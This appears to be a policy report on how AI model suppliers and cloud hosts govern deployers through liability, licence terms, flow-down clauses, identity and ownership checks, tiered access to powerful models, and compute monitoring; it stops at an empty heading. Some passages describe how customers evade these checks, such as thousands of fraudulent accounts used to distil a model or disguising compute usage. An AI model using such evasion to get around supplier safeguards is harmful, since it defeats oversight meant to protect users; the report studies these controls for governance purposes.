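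The bill might weaken the pressure on some deployers. A court would have to drop a deployer from the case if the developer was present and able to pay, unless the deployer had modified or misused the system. A toymaker would probably gain little, since the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or produces an AI product. An employer that bought a hiring tool could gain more. The *AI LEAD Act* page on the tracker wtfvote.us lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

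### Supervision or ignorance

Liability makes a deployer's accidents costly for the supplier, but it can also make knowing about them costly. Suppose a toymaker's product has a 1% chance each year of causing harm worth $20 million in damages, and that monitoring by the supplier would cut the chance to 0.4%. If a court would hold an ignorant supplier liable 10% of the time and an informed one 50% of the time, the supplier's expected damages are:

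- without monitoring: 1% × 10% × $20 million = $20,000
- with monitoring: 0.4% × 50% × $20 million = $40,000

Monitoring prevents more than half of the harm but doubles the supplier's expected damages. If the supplier faced a 50% chance of liability regardless of what it knew, its expected damages without monitoring would be $100,000. Monitoring would then save it $60,000 a year, more than the $50,000 that monitoring costs.

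The banking cases that the Florida court relied on show the first pattern. Courts have held that a bank does not have actual knowledge of a customer's fraud just because it disregarded red flags. But in a case against Wells Fargo, the plaintiff alleged that the bank's fraud investigator had looked into a customer's accounts and found unusual activity, and an appeals court ruled that this could show knowledge. AI companies face a similar problem after *Garcia*, where Google's research into the dangers of its own model became the basis for inferring that it knew about Character Technologies' product.

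Under aiding-and-abetting law, a supplier is therefore safer if it sells a standard service to everyone and asks few questions. It can also protect itself with a disclaimer and an indemnity. Williams and colleagues note that developers already disclaim liability for modified models, and that a contract can decide which company bears the cost. But a disclaimer between two companies doesn't bind an injured child who never signed it, and an indemnity from a toymaker is worth only what the toymaker can pay.

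Rules that don't depend on knowledge give suppliers a better reason to supervise deployers. The component-maker claim in *Garcia* relied on such a rule, and a supplier can also be liable for negligence if it should have foreseen a danger and could have controlled it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable without proof of fault. Article 55 of the AI Act goes further by requiring developers to look for systemic risks, so they can't lawfully avoid learning about them.

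Even a supplier that wants to avoid liability may prefer to cut off a deployer once it learns of a problem, as OpenAI did with Kumma's maker. This is cheaper than supervising the deployer's repairs and leaves less doubt about the supplier's position. So for now, liability probably encourages use restrictions, indemnities and quick terminations more than requirements for deployers' safety practices. Lawmakers could change that by making suppliers liable whether or not they knew of a danger, while preventing plaintiffs from using a supplier's reasonable monitoring as evidence against it. Congress gave online services similar protection for monitoring when it overrode the Prodigy decision.

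## Safety terms in model licences and service contracts

Model suppliers put safety terms in service contracts, which govern API access, and in licences, which permit people to copy and use open-weight models on certain terms. The two often contain similar prohibitions, but the legal consequences of a breach can differ.

### What the terms ask of a deployer

Conditions on who can be a customer are brief. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit customers to the countries Anthropic supports and exclude people and places under US sanctions. Customers must also answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service, which is a much weaker duty than submitting to an audit. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract, excluded embargoed countries and anyone under trade sanctions.

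Use restrictions are far more numerous. Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model, forbids using it to operate "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Klyman points out that Meta did not define critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, so the ban could apply to a robotics company that uses Llama to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. The Responsible AI licence that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024).

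Practice requirements are rarer and mostly concern what the deployer tells people. Anthropic's customers must warn their own users not to rely on the model's factual claims without checking them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers who generate synthetic voices to disclose that the speech comes from AI. The 2024 usage policies of both companies went further and called for a qualified professional to review certain legal, medical and financial advice. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bars customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent, so a company that builds the model into a toy needs a way to obtain that consent.

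These clauses rarely set a standard. The consent clause does not specify how a toymaker should check that the person who ticked the box is a parent. The 2026 terms require users of OpenAI's Dots agents to provide oversight "appropriate to the task", which leaves users to judge what is appropriate. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibits "failure to employ legally required age-gating", which only repeats an existing legal duty.

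OpenAI also uses a reward, promising to cover its API customers' costs if someone sues them for intellectual property infringement over the model's output. A customer loses this protection if it disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides, so it has a reason to leave them on even if OpenAI never checks. A supplier could offer similar protection against injury claims to toymakers that keep records of their testing, though the cost would be much less predictable.

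### Klyman's count

Klyman's study shows that the terms focus heavily on use restrictions. Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line, listed every use that any of them prohibited, and recorded which policies named it. The list, last updated in April 2024, has 127 categories. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but medical advice in only eight and weapons in seven. Anthropic named 69 of the categories, more than any other developer.

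A longer list of prohibited uses does not necessarily make a policy stricter. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content in general terms, and more than 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal anyway. Developers of open-weight models named more prohibited uses on average than developers of closed models (24.5 against 20). Klyman suggests one reason may be that a prohibition has fewer drawbacks for a developer that can't enforce it against individual users.

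Many developers also used these policies to restrict competitors. Of the 30 developers, six prohibited customers from training other models on their model's output, and another 16 prohibited building a competing service. By comparison with those 22, 21 explicitly prohibited harm to children, although the general ban on illegal content covers the worst of that harm. Anthropic and OpenAI still restrict competing models. In July 2024, Meta began allowing people to train other models on the output of Llama 3.1, on the condition that the resulting models have names beginning with "Llama".

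The variety in developers' policies is a problem for cloud hosts that sell many developers' models. Amazon Web Services offered models from seven of the developers in the study, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. Such a host has to either enforce several sets of rules or apply the strictest rule in each category to everyone. Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built the tools to do either.

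### Flow-down clauses

A deployer's customers usually have no contract with the model supplier. Under the enterprise terms of xAI (2025), letting a deployer serve its own users creates no "direct contractual relationship" between xAI and those users. Suppliers therefore make the deployer responsible for its users' conduct. OpenAI's services agreement holds the deployer responsible for everything people do through its application and requires it to promise that it "will not permit" them to break OpenAI's policies. A newer version of the agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to service terms. The copy that OpenAI offers to US government buyers has the same wording on users.

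A flow-down clause requires the deployer to write the supplier's rule into its own contracts. Under OpenAI's terms for synthetic voices, for example, customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and "must require End Users to comply" with the same rule.

Suppose a company builds a narration app on this service and an advertising agency subscribes to it. The app company has to include the disclosure rule in the agency's contract. If the agency then publishes an advertisement without the disclosure, it breaches that contract, and the app company can sue it or close its account. OpenAI has no contract with the agency. It can put pressure on the app company, but if it suspends the service, every other subscriber loses the app too. The clause works well only if the app company would rather lose one agency than risk losing access to OpenAI's service.

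Anthropic's terms apply to "Customer and its Users". Users who never accepted the terms have not promised Anthropic anything, but Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that one of the customer's users is breaking the rules. Anthropic (2024) also published its own terms for customers who used Claude through Google's Vertex cloud service, rather than relying on Google as a middleman. Those terms included the same regional limits on customers and their users.

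Open-weight licences are meant to pass terms on to later users even when the developer provides no continuing service. Meta's licence forbids a company to use Llama 2 for a prohibited purpose or "allow others to use" it for one. Other licences often require anyone who passes on the model to include the original terms. But Klyman reports a critic's objection that Responsible AI licences don't oblige a company to enforce the restrictions against the next recipient, and that the developer can't sue that recipient either.

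California has made one flow-down clause compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires covered developers of generative AI to include a feature that marks output as AI-generated. When they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to preserve the feature. A developer that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This clause has better legal support than most practice requirements because the duty to stop comes from the statute as well as the licence.

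### Conditions and promises

The legal force of a licence term depends on whether it is a condition or a promise. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it, and a licence lets someone else do so. If a term is a condition, the permission lasts only while the user complies. A user who breaks it is copying without permission, which is infringement. The owner can ask a court to stop the copying, and can sue even someone who never agreed to the licence.

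If the term is only a promise (a covenant), breaking it is a breach of contract. The owner can sue only someone who made the promise, and can usually recover only the money it lost.

Henderson and Lemley cite two American cases on the distinction. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied free software for controlling model trains without giving the credit its licence required. An appeals court treated the requirement as a condition that the author could enforce through copyright. *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, and that the ban on automatic play had no such connection.

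A rule that a toymaker must check ages concerns how the toymaker treats children and has little to do with copying. Under the *MDY* decision, the rule would probably be a promise even if copyright protected the model. Calling it a condition in the licence would not by itself connect it to copying.

A promise of this kind is hard to enforce through damages. If a toymaker skips its age checks, a child may be harmed, but the model supplier loses nothing unless someone sues it or its reputation suffers. OpenAI's services agreement also caps what a customer can owe OpenAI at the amount the customer paid it over the previous 12 months, unless the breach is deliberate or grossly negligent. For a toymaker that pays $30,000 a year, the cap is far below the $200,000 a year that age checks and testing cost in the earlier example.

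The limit doesn't apply to indemnities. If an injured child's family sues OpenAI over the toy and wins $2 million, the toymaker has agreed to repay all of it. The indemnity in OpenAI's terms covers any claim related to the customer's application, so the toymaker owes the money even if it followed every rule. The indemnity in Anthropic's terms covers claims over the customer's inputs and over uses that break Anthropic's policies, so following those policies may reduce what the customer has to pay, which gives it somewhat more reason to comply.

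A supplier that offers its model through an API seldom needs a court to enforce its terms, because it can cut off access. Anthropic can end its contract with any customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its policies. It can also change its terms on 30 days' notice, so it could add a testing requirement for all its customers. A large customer may have enough bargaining power to press for looser terms, as the Pentagon did in seeking a contract that allowed "any lawful use". The developer of an open-weight model can attach new terms to its next model, but people who already have the earlier model keep the old licence.

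### Are the restrictions enforceable?

Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these restrictions may have little legal force in the United States. They begin with copyright, which in US law requires a human author. A model's weights probably have no human author, because an automated training process produces them. Even if the developer's staff contributed enough to count as authors, copyright does not protect functional things, and the weights serve as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer might also struggle to claim copyright in training data stored inside the model, because most of that data came from other people and developers facing lawsuits tend to argue that their models rarely or never reproduce it.

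The model's output has the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to recognise this, since their contracts transfer the company's rights in the output, "if any", to the customer.

If copyright does not apply, breaching a licence cannot be copyright infringement, and the developer has to rely on contract law. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who trains a model on output that a customer posted online has not agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from a friend probably has not either. Federal copyright law can also override a contract that forbids copying material the law leaves free to copy, though US courts disagree about when it does. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, because competition law and related doctrines also count against them. They also doubt that laws against hacking and breaking digital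 locks would help much.

Developers' conduct supports this view. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms by the end of 2024, despite clear violations. When websites used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent, the San Francisco city attorney sued the websites, but the models' developers did not. Meta sent takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence about API contracts, because OpenAI and Anthropic send disputes to private arbitration, where rulings may never become public.

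Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competition harmful and worry that broad terms discourage honest research into models' flaws. But they acknowledge that developers would have fewer tools against misuse without enforceable terms, and they want legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly.

Klyman expects most companies to follow the terms anyway. This is a partial answer, since a company with lawyers has little reason to become the test case. Compliance is plausible for a ban on spreading disinformation, which costs an honest company nothing, but less plausible for a requirement to adopt expensive safety practices.

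Another possible answer is that courts have treated open-source software licences as enforceable. Besides *Jacobsen*, a French appeals court awarded substantial damages in 2024 against the telecoms company Orange for breaking one. But these cases concerned code that people had written, so copyright clearly existed. They don't settle whether a model's weights can be licensed in the same way.

Much of the argument doesn't apply to a deployer with API access. The toymaker has accepted a contract, and the supplier can stop the service without proving that it owns anything. Copyright law is also less likely to override a promise to check ages than a ban on training competing models, because the promise doesn't restrict copying. The objection is serious for open-weight models. Their terms may bind only people who have accepted them, so they are useful only if each company that passes on the model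 also passes on the terms.

### What happens to licence terms downstream

The terms usually get lost. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models to finished software. They collected the licence labels of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, for Python programs that used them. They analysed the code's structure to find commands that load or run a model, which excluded projects that only mentioned one in a comment. This left nearly 140,000 projects and 6,999 models.

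They found 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 35.5% of them (128,568), the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, such as Llama's or a Responsible AI licence, and the project had a permissive one. A permissive licence allows almost any use as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to a project with the same kind of licence.

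The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that a project must include the model's original terms, because machine-learning licences commonly require this. When they applied a European Union compatibility table designed for ordinary software, the rate fell to 3.2%. A table from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%. They reasonably object that the older tables leave out restrictions on use. But their rule may be too strict for some projects. A program can load a model from Hugging Face by name without containing a copy of it, and the program's permissive licence may then cover only its own code.

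Carelessness probably explains much of the loss, because the text of permissive licences is often lost too, and those licences contain no safety terms for anyone to avoid. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) examined 124,278 chains that each ran from a dataset through a model to an application. Only 4.2% of the models with a permissive label came with the full text of the licence, compared with 91.9% of the applications. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

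The researchers then checked applications built on models that did have both, and found that the applications kept the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Copying a notice takes almost no effort, so developers who leave it out have probably not thought about the licence. A developer who drops Llama's use restrictions may be equally inattentive, and not necessarily planning to break them.

Machine-learning licences are usually lost when a model is built into an application, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026). The study covered 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, and in 62.3% of them at least one item had no identifiable licence. In the rest, machine-learning licences passed from dataset to model 55.8% of the time, but from model to application only 4.2% of the time. Permissive licences lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of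 cases. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had an identifiable licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence.

These studies measured licence labels, which are weak evidence of behaviour. The 314 applications may do nothing that StarCoder's licence prohibits, and an application that kept the licence could still be used for surveillance. The sample is also unusual, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data and the two 2026 studies could not trace the rest. Dropping the label also does not release a developer who accepted StarCoder's terms from those terms.

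The missing label matters more for someone who copies one of the 314 applications, because that person may never learn that StarCoder's licence forbids certain uses. If copyright protects the weights, that person still needs the owner's permission to copy them. If Henderson and Lemley are right that it probably doesn't, the restrictions may not bind that person at all. A requirement to follow safety practices would be lost in the same way. Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to add a contract or to control who can download the model.

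API access avoids most of this problem, because anyone who copies a project that uses a company's API normally needs an API account to run it, and has to accept the supplier's current terms to get one. This applies even if the project itself has a permissive licence, as 81.5% of GitHub projects that used companies' APIs did in a preliminary check for the 2025 audit.

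## Customer checks before access to a model

A deployer accepts its supplier's terms when it opens an API account. This is also the easiest time for the supplier to find out who the deployer is and what it plans to build, because nobody has bought the deployer's product yet and so nobody would lose service if the supplier refused access.

### What each sign-up step establishes

Most suppliers start by asking customers for an email address and a payment card, and having them tick a box to accept the supplier's terms. The email address and card show that someone can receive messages and pay. A bank has probably checked the cardholder's identity, but the supplier doesn't see the bank's records. Ticking the box forms a contract, even if the supplier has little idea who the customer is.

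In 2025 OpenAI added a further check for API customers who want access to some of its more advanced models. According to its help page *API Organization Verification*, someone at the customer organisation must submit a government-issued identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check identifies that person but doesn't show what the organisation sells or who owns it.

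Identity checks still make it harder for a banned customer to return. If a toymaker can open a new account under another name in 15 minutes, its loss from a cut-off (L in the earlier deterrence model) is close to zero, and better detection makes almost no difference. FoloToy still advertised access to GPT-5.1 after OpenAI cut it off, though OpenAI said the ban remained in place. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have opened a new account under a different name, but FoloToy's claim may also be false. An identity check would slow such a return, although a company with ten employees could use a different employee's identity document for each new account.

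A supplier can also ask what the customer intends to build. The answer is useful even though a customer can easily lie. A toymaker's declaration, for example, may be the supplier's only warning that children will use the product, because logs don't show a speaker's age. The supplier can then send the toymaker its rules for children's products and watch the account more closely. If the toymaker lied, the supplier can show this by comparing the declaration with the toy's packaging, which is much easier than proving that the toymaker skipped its safety tests.

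### The PIRG sign-up test

In *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, published on March 2, 2026, R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, examined how much suppliers ask customers. They applied for developer access from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. According to da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", so anyone who read the application could have guessed that the product was an AI toy.

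Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required only basic information, such as an email address and a card number, and asked researchers "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time. Landymore doesn't name the three platforms or say whether the answers to Anthropic's questions affected what the researchers could do, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's sign-up was stricter or only collected more information.

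The researchers applied only once to each supplier, but sign-up forms are usually much the same for everyone, so this is good evidence that four of the five suppliers did not routinely ask about children. It is weaker evidence about checks that only some customers face. If each of the four picked one new account in five for closer review, the researchers would have a 41% chance of not being reviewed by any of them.

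The sign-up test also ended with a prototype. A company that sells thousands of bears sends far more traffic, which gives the supplier more chances to notice a problem. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text automatically) to help prevent its services from being used to harm minors, but the test couldn't show how well those work on a toy already on sale.

PIRG's campaigners described the test results more broadly. WISPIRG's *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), an email to supporters, says that AI companies do "almost no vetting" of outside developers and that practically anyone with a credit card can get access. The test supports this for ordinary accounts at four suppliers, but it didn't cover the separate approval that suppliers require for their most dangerous models.

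Google has the weakest case for not asking customers whether they plan to make a product for children, because it bans such products altogether. A question on the form would stop an honest toymaker that had not read the terms, and adding it would take Google almost no effort. OpenAI leaves children's safety to the toymaker, but it would still need to know which customers have taken on that responsibility. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for kids.

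Even a thorough sign-up process misses a toymaker that gets the model through someone else. In December 2025 the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that OpenAI had no direct relationship with Alilo, one of the toymakers whose products PIRG had tested, and was investigating whether Alilo used its API at all. If Alilo had bought access from a reseller, OpenAI's questions would have gone to the reseller. OpenAI would need a flow-down clause requiring the reseller to ask the toymaker the same questions and pass on the answers.

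### Who owns the customer

A company in an excluded country can often get around a geographic restriction by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic tried to close this gap with a rule announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. Anthropic already refused customers located in China and other unsupported countries. Under the new rule it also refuses companies anywhere whose ownership puts them under the control of those countries, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered there.

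Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to support foreign militaries or train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue.

Checking ownership takes much more work than checking an identity document. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a toymaker in Malaysia. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the toymaker, which is less than a majority. But it controls the holding company, which controls the toymaker. Anthropic's rule is based on control, with majority ownership as one example, so it probably excludes the toymaker. To discover this, Anthropic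 would need to know the shareholders at both levels, and it may have to rely on the toymaker to name them.

Honest companies can usually meet identity conditions easily, but a rule against majority Chinese ownership is an exception. A toymaker with such owners can't comply without replacing them, even if it tests its products carefully, while a careless American competitor passes. The rule may be justified on security grounds, but it doesn't make toys safer.

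Companies can also evade the ownership rule. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 each on average, so many could have looked like ordinary customers. A company willing to open thousands of false accounts will also lie about its shareholders, so the rule is more likely to stop companies that buy under their own names.

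### Verification for the strongest models

Suppliers ask customers for much more before providing models that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could look for flaws in important software. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* then announced access for about 150 more organisations, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

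Anthropic soon split its strongest models into two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the June launch of Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, less than three months after Anthropic decided that no existing safeguards were sufficient. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, use the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit some of its work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists.

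The security programme has three levels of access, which also cover some of Anthropic's less powerful models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that a developer doesn't need approval to review code or fix known flaws, but may need it to test whether an attack works or to carry out an authorised break-in. Organisations that use the API or Claude's enterprise plan can apply for any level. Customers on smaller plans, independent researchers and people who hunt for software bugs for rewards can apply only for Defense Access.

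Anthropic says applicants have to provide details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work, and an attestation that they have the security controls required for the level they want. The attestation is the weakest part because a company can sign one without having the controls. But a false statement would give Anthropic a clear reason to withdraw access. An organisation applies once and its administrators then choose which staff get access, so Anthropic also depends on the customer to check its own employees.

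OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, relied more on identity when it started in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. All users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit activities such as stealing data and testing systems without permission.

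OpenAI set stricter conditions for biology. In its safety document for GPT-5, published in August 2025, it described a special access programme for life scientists. Under it, the model would answer detailed questions that it normally refuses, but would still refuse to help make weapons. OpenAI said it would consider the applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use, so it could reject a laboratory with a worthwhile project because of how the laboratory handled dangerous material.

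A government can overrule a supplier's decision about who qualifies for access. Soon after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to both models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. Even customers that had passed Anthropic's checks lost access. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval.

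### What the checks cost

Anthropic's programme for security teams was free when it covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, but applying takes time, which a company with a compliance department can spare more easily than a two-person start-up. Independent researchers can't qualify for anything above the lowest level. This is awkward for security research, where individuals working alone have long found serious flaws. Anthropic may have judged that it can't confirm an individual's security controls as easily as a company's.

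Fraud can also lead suppliers to tighten checks on the routes meant for small customers. After finding the false accounts in February 2026, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes people most often exploited to create false accounts.

Refusals do little to hinder most scientists. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But these scores are averages over many fields, so they don't show how strongly the safeguards affect a few of them. A virologist whose daily work triggers the safeguards could find Fable nearly useless.

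Verification also reduces privacy. BlueDot Impact points out that linking people's identities to what they type could expose sensitive information, particularly when they use a chatbot as a therapist or close friend. Businesses have a similar concern about their secrets. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. Some API customers had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, and it earlier told them to set up a separate workspace where it could retain data. It now plans a system that would check prompts and responses automatically while they stay on the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, eligible security customers that already have a no-storage arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

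Storing conversations would be harder to justify for a talking toy, because they would be a child's. A toymaker can prove its identity and submit test results without sharing anything its users say, so a check before launch may intrude less on their privacy than monitoring afterwards.

### Matching the check to the risk

The usual answer to these costs is to check riskier customers more thoroughly. For models with dangerous capabilities, BlueDot suggests that suppliers verify identities, ask for evidence of responsible use and build a risk profile for each customer that defines what would count as suspicious. It also suggests reporting suspicious activity to the police. Suppliers could relax the checks once society has adapted and a capability is no longer dangerous.

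The existing programmes measure risk mainly by what the model can do, which is sensible for hacking and biological weapons but misses the risks from toys. The toy bear Kumma ran on GPT-4o, which was old and ordinary by the time PIRG tested the bear. The danger came from putting the model in a toy for young children without adequate safeguards. Most toymakers will not have to provide any evidence if suppliers require it only from customers who want their strongest models.

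Sorting customers by intended use would cover toymakers and need not be expensive. Suppose a supplier has 20,000 business customers and a full review costs $500. Reviewing all of them would cost $10 million. If 2% said at sign-up that they were making products for children, reviewing only those 400 would cost $200,000. Some toymakers would lie to avoid the review, but the supplier could search for toys that advertise its model, as PIRG did for Gemini.

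The supplier could also delay the review until the toymaker is ready to sell. It could let anyone build a prototype with a low traffic limit, then ask for test results and a description of the age checks before raising the limit. A student or start-up could start experimenting within minutes, and the toymaker would have to show its safety work while it still had a strong reason to cooperate.

OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Registration was therefore workable when OpenAI had far fewer customers, but reviewing every application would be much harder now. Limiting registration to products for children and other vulnerable users would keep the number of reviews manageable.

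Approval before launch would still cover only the version the supplier reviewed. A toymaker can rewrite the toy's instructions or loosen its filters the next day without opening a new account, so the supplier would also have to require notice of major changes and find a way to detect unreported ones.

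## Customer checks by cloud hosts

A toymaker that downloads an open-weight model doesn't fill in a model supplier's sign-up form, so if it rents computers to run the model, its cloud host is the only supplier left that could check who it is and what it is building. Microsoft's blueprint of May 2023 called for checks like these but left the details open. Egan and Heim worked out a procedure later that year in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). At the time, US hosts did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted the government to require this, but only for the few customers that train the most capable models.

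### Egan and Heim's procedure

The checks begin when the total number of calculations a customer buys reaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at roughly the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. A host can work out a customer's total from its own bills, without looking at the customer's code or data, because it charges by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and knows each chip's top speed. For example, an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so a customer that rents 10,000 of them for 30 days can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

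Customers rarely reach such totals unexpectedly. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more. For customers in between, the host would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

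To pass the check, a company would have to give its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number and lists of directors and board members. It would also have to give the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies. The host would compare these details with government registers.

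The customer would also describe broadly how it planned to use the computers, and the host would check anyone the customer sublet them to. The host would watch for usage that didn't fit the description. For example, a customer might say it only wanted to run a finished model, then use the chips in a way that looked like training a new one.

Hosts would keep records of the large customers they accepted and refused, and report some of them to the government. They might report a customer that was on a US sanctions list, had strong ties to a country of concern, couldn't explain its funding, or asked for far more computing power than the leading models needed. The government could order a host to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules, and could fine a host that deliberately ignored them.

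Almost everything on this list checks either the customer's identity or the scale of their use. The exception is that a host might ask customers to confirm that they follow safe development practices and cybersecurity standards. Egan and Heim proposed that hosts do this only if the government made the AI companies' 2023 voluntary safety commitments mandatory.

### What a host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a cloud host. As a securer, the host protects models and data from theft. As a record-keeper, it logs who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks who customers are and whether their claims about their work are true. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws computing power when a customer breaks the rules.

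Suppose the law required developers to notify the government before a large training run. A cloud host would log each customer's usage, ask large customers for proof that they had done so, and refuse to start the run without it. If a customer claimed to be training several small models instead, the host could check that claim against the pattern of usage.

How well a cloud host can check its customers depends on what it can observe. Heim and colleagues studied this by reviewing hosts' privacy policies and interviewing six commercial hosts.

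| Information | Do hosts collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, billing addresses, payment cards, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Types of chip rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | In part, probably by slowing the work down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts do | In part, probably by slowing the work down |
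| Code, training data and model settings | No | Hosts normally can't inspect it |

The middle rows of the table are enough for a host to estimate how much computing a job uses and make a good guess at its type. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the internet, while a model serving the public constantly exchanges data with its users.

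Researchers tested software on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, and it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers' jobs vary more than these did, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a host runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that it has to report. Software that is right 95% of the time would flag 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the other 980. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms, so the host should ask the customer about a flagged job before telling a regulator.

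A host can't see whether a customer tested its model for safety, because the evidence is in the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually help. The chip runs a job in a sealed area and produces a signed statement about it, so a developer could prove, without revealing the model, that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated this in commercial use. Until hosts can rely on it, they have to accept a document as evidence of testing, much as Anthropic accepts an attestation of a customer's security controls.

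### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

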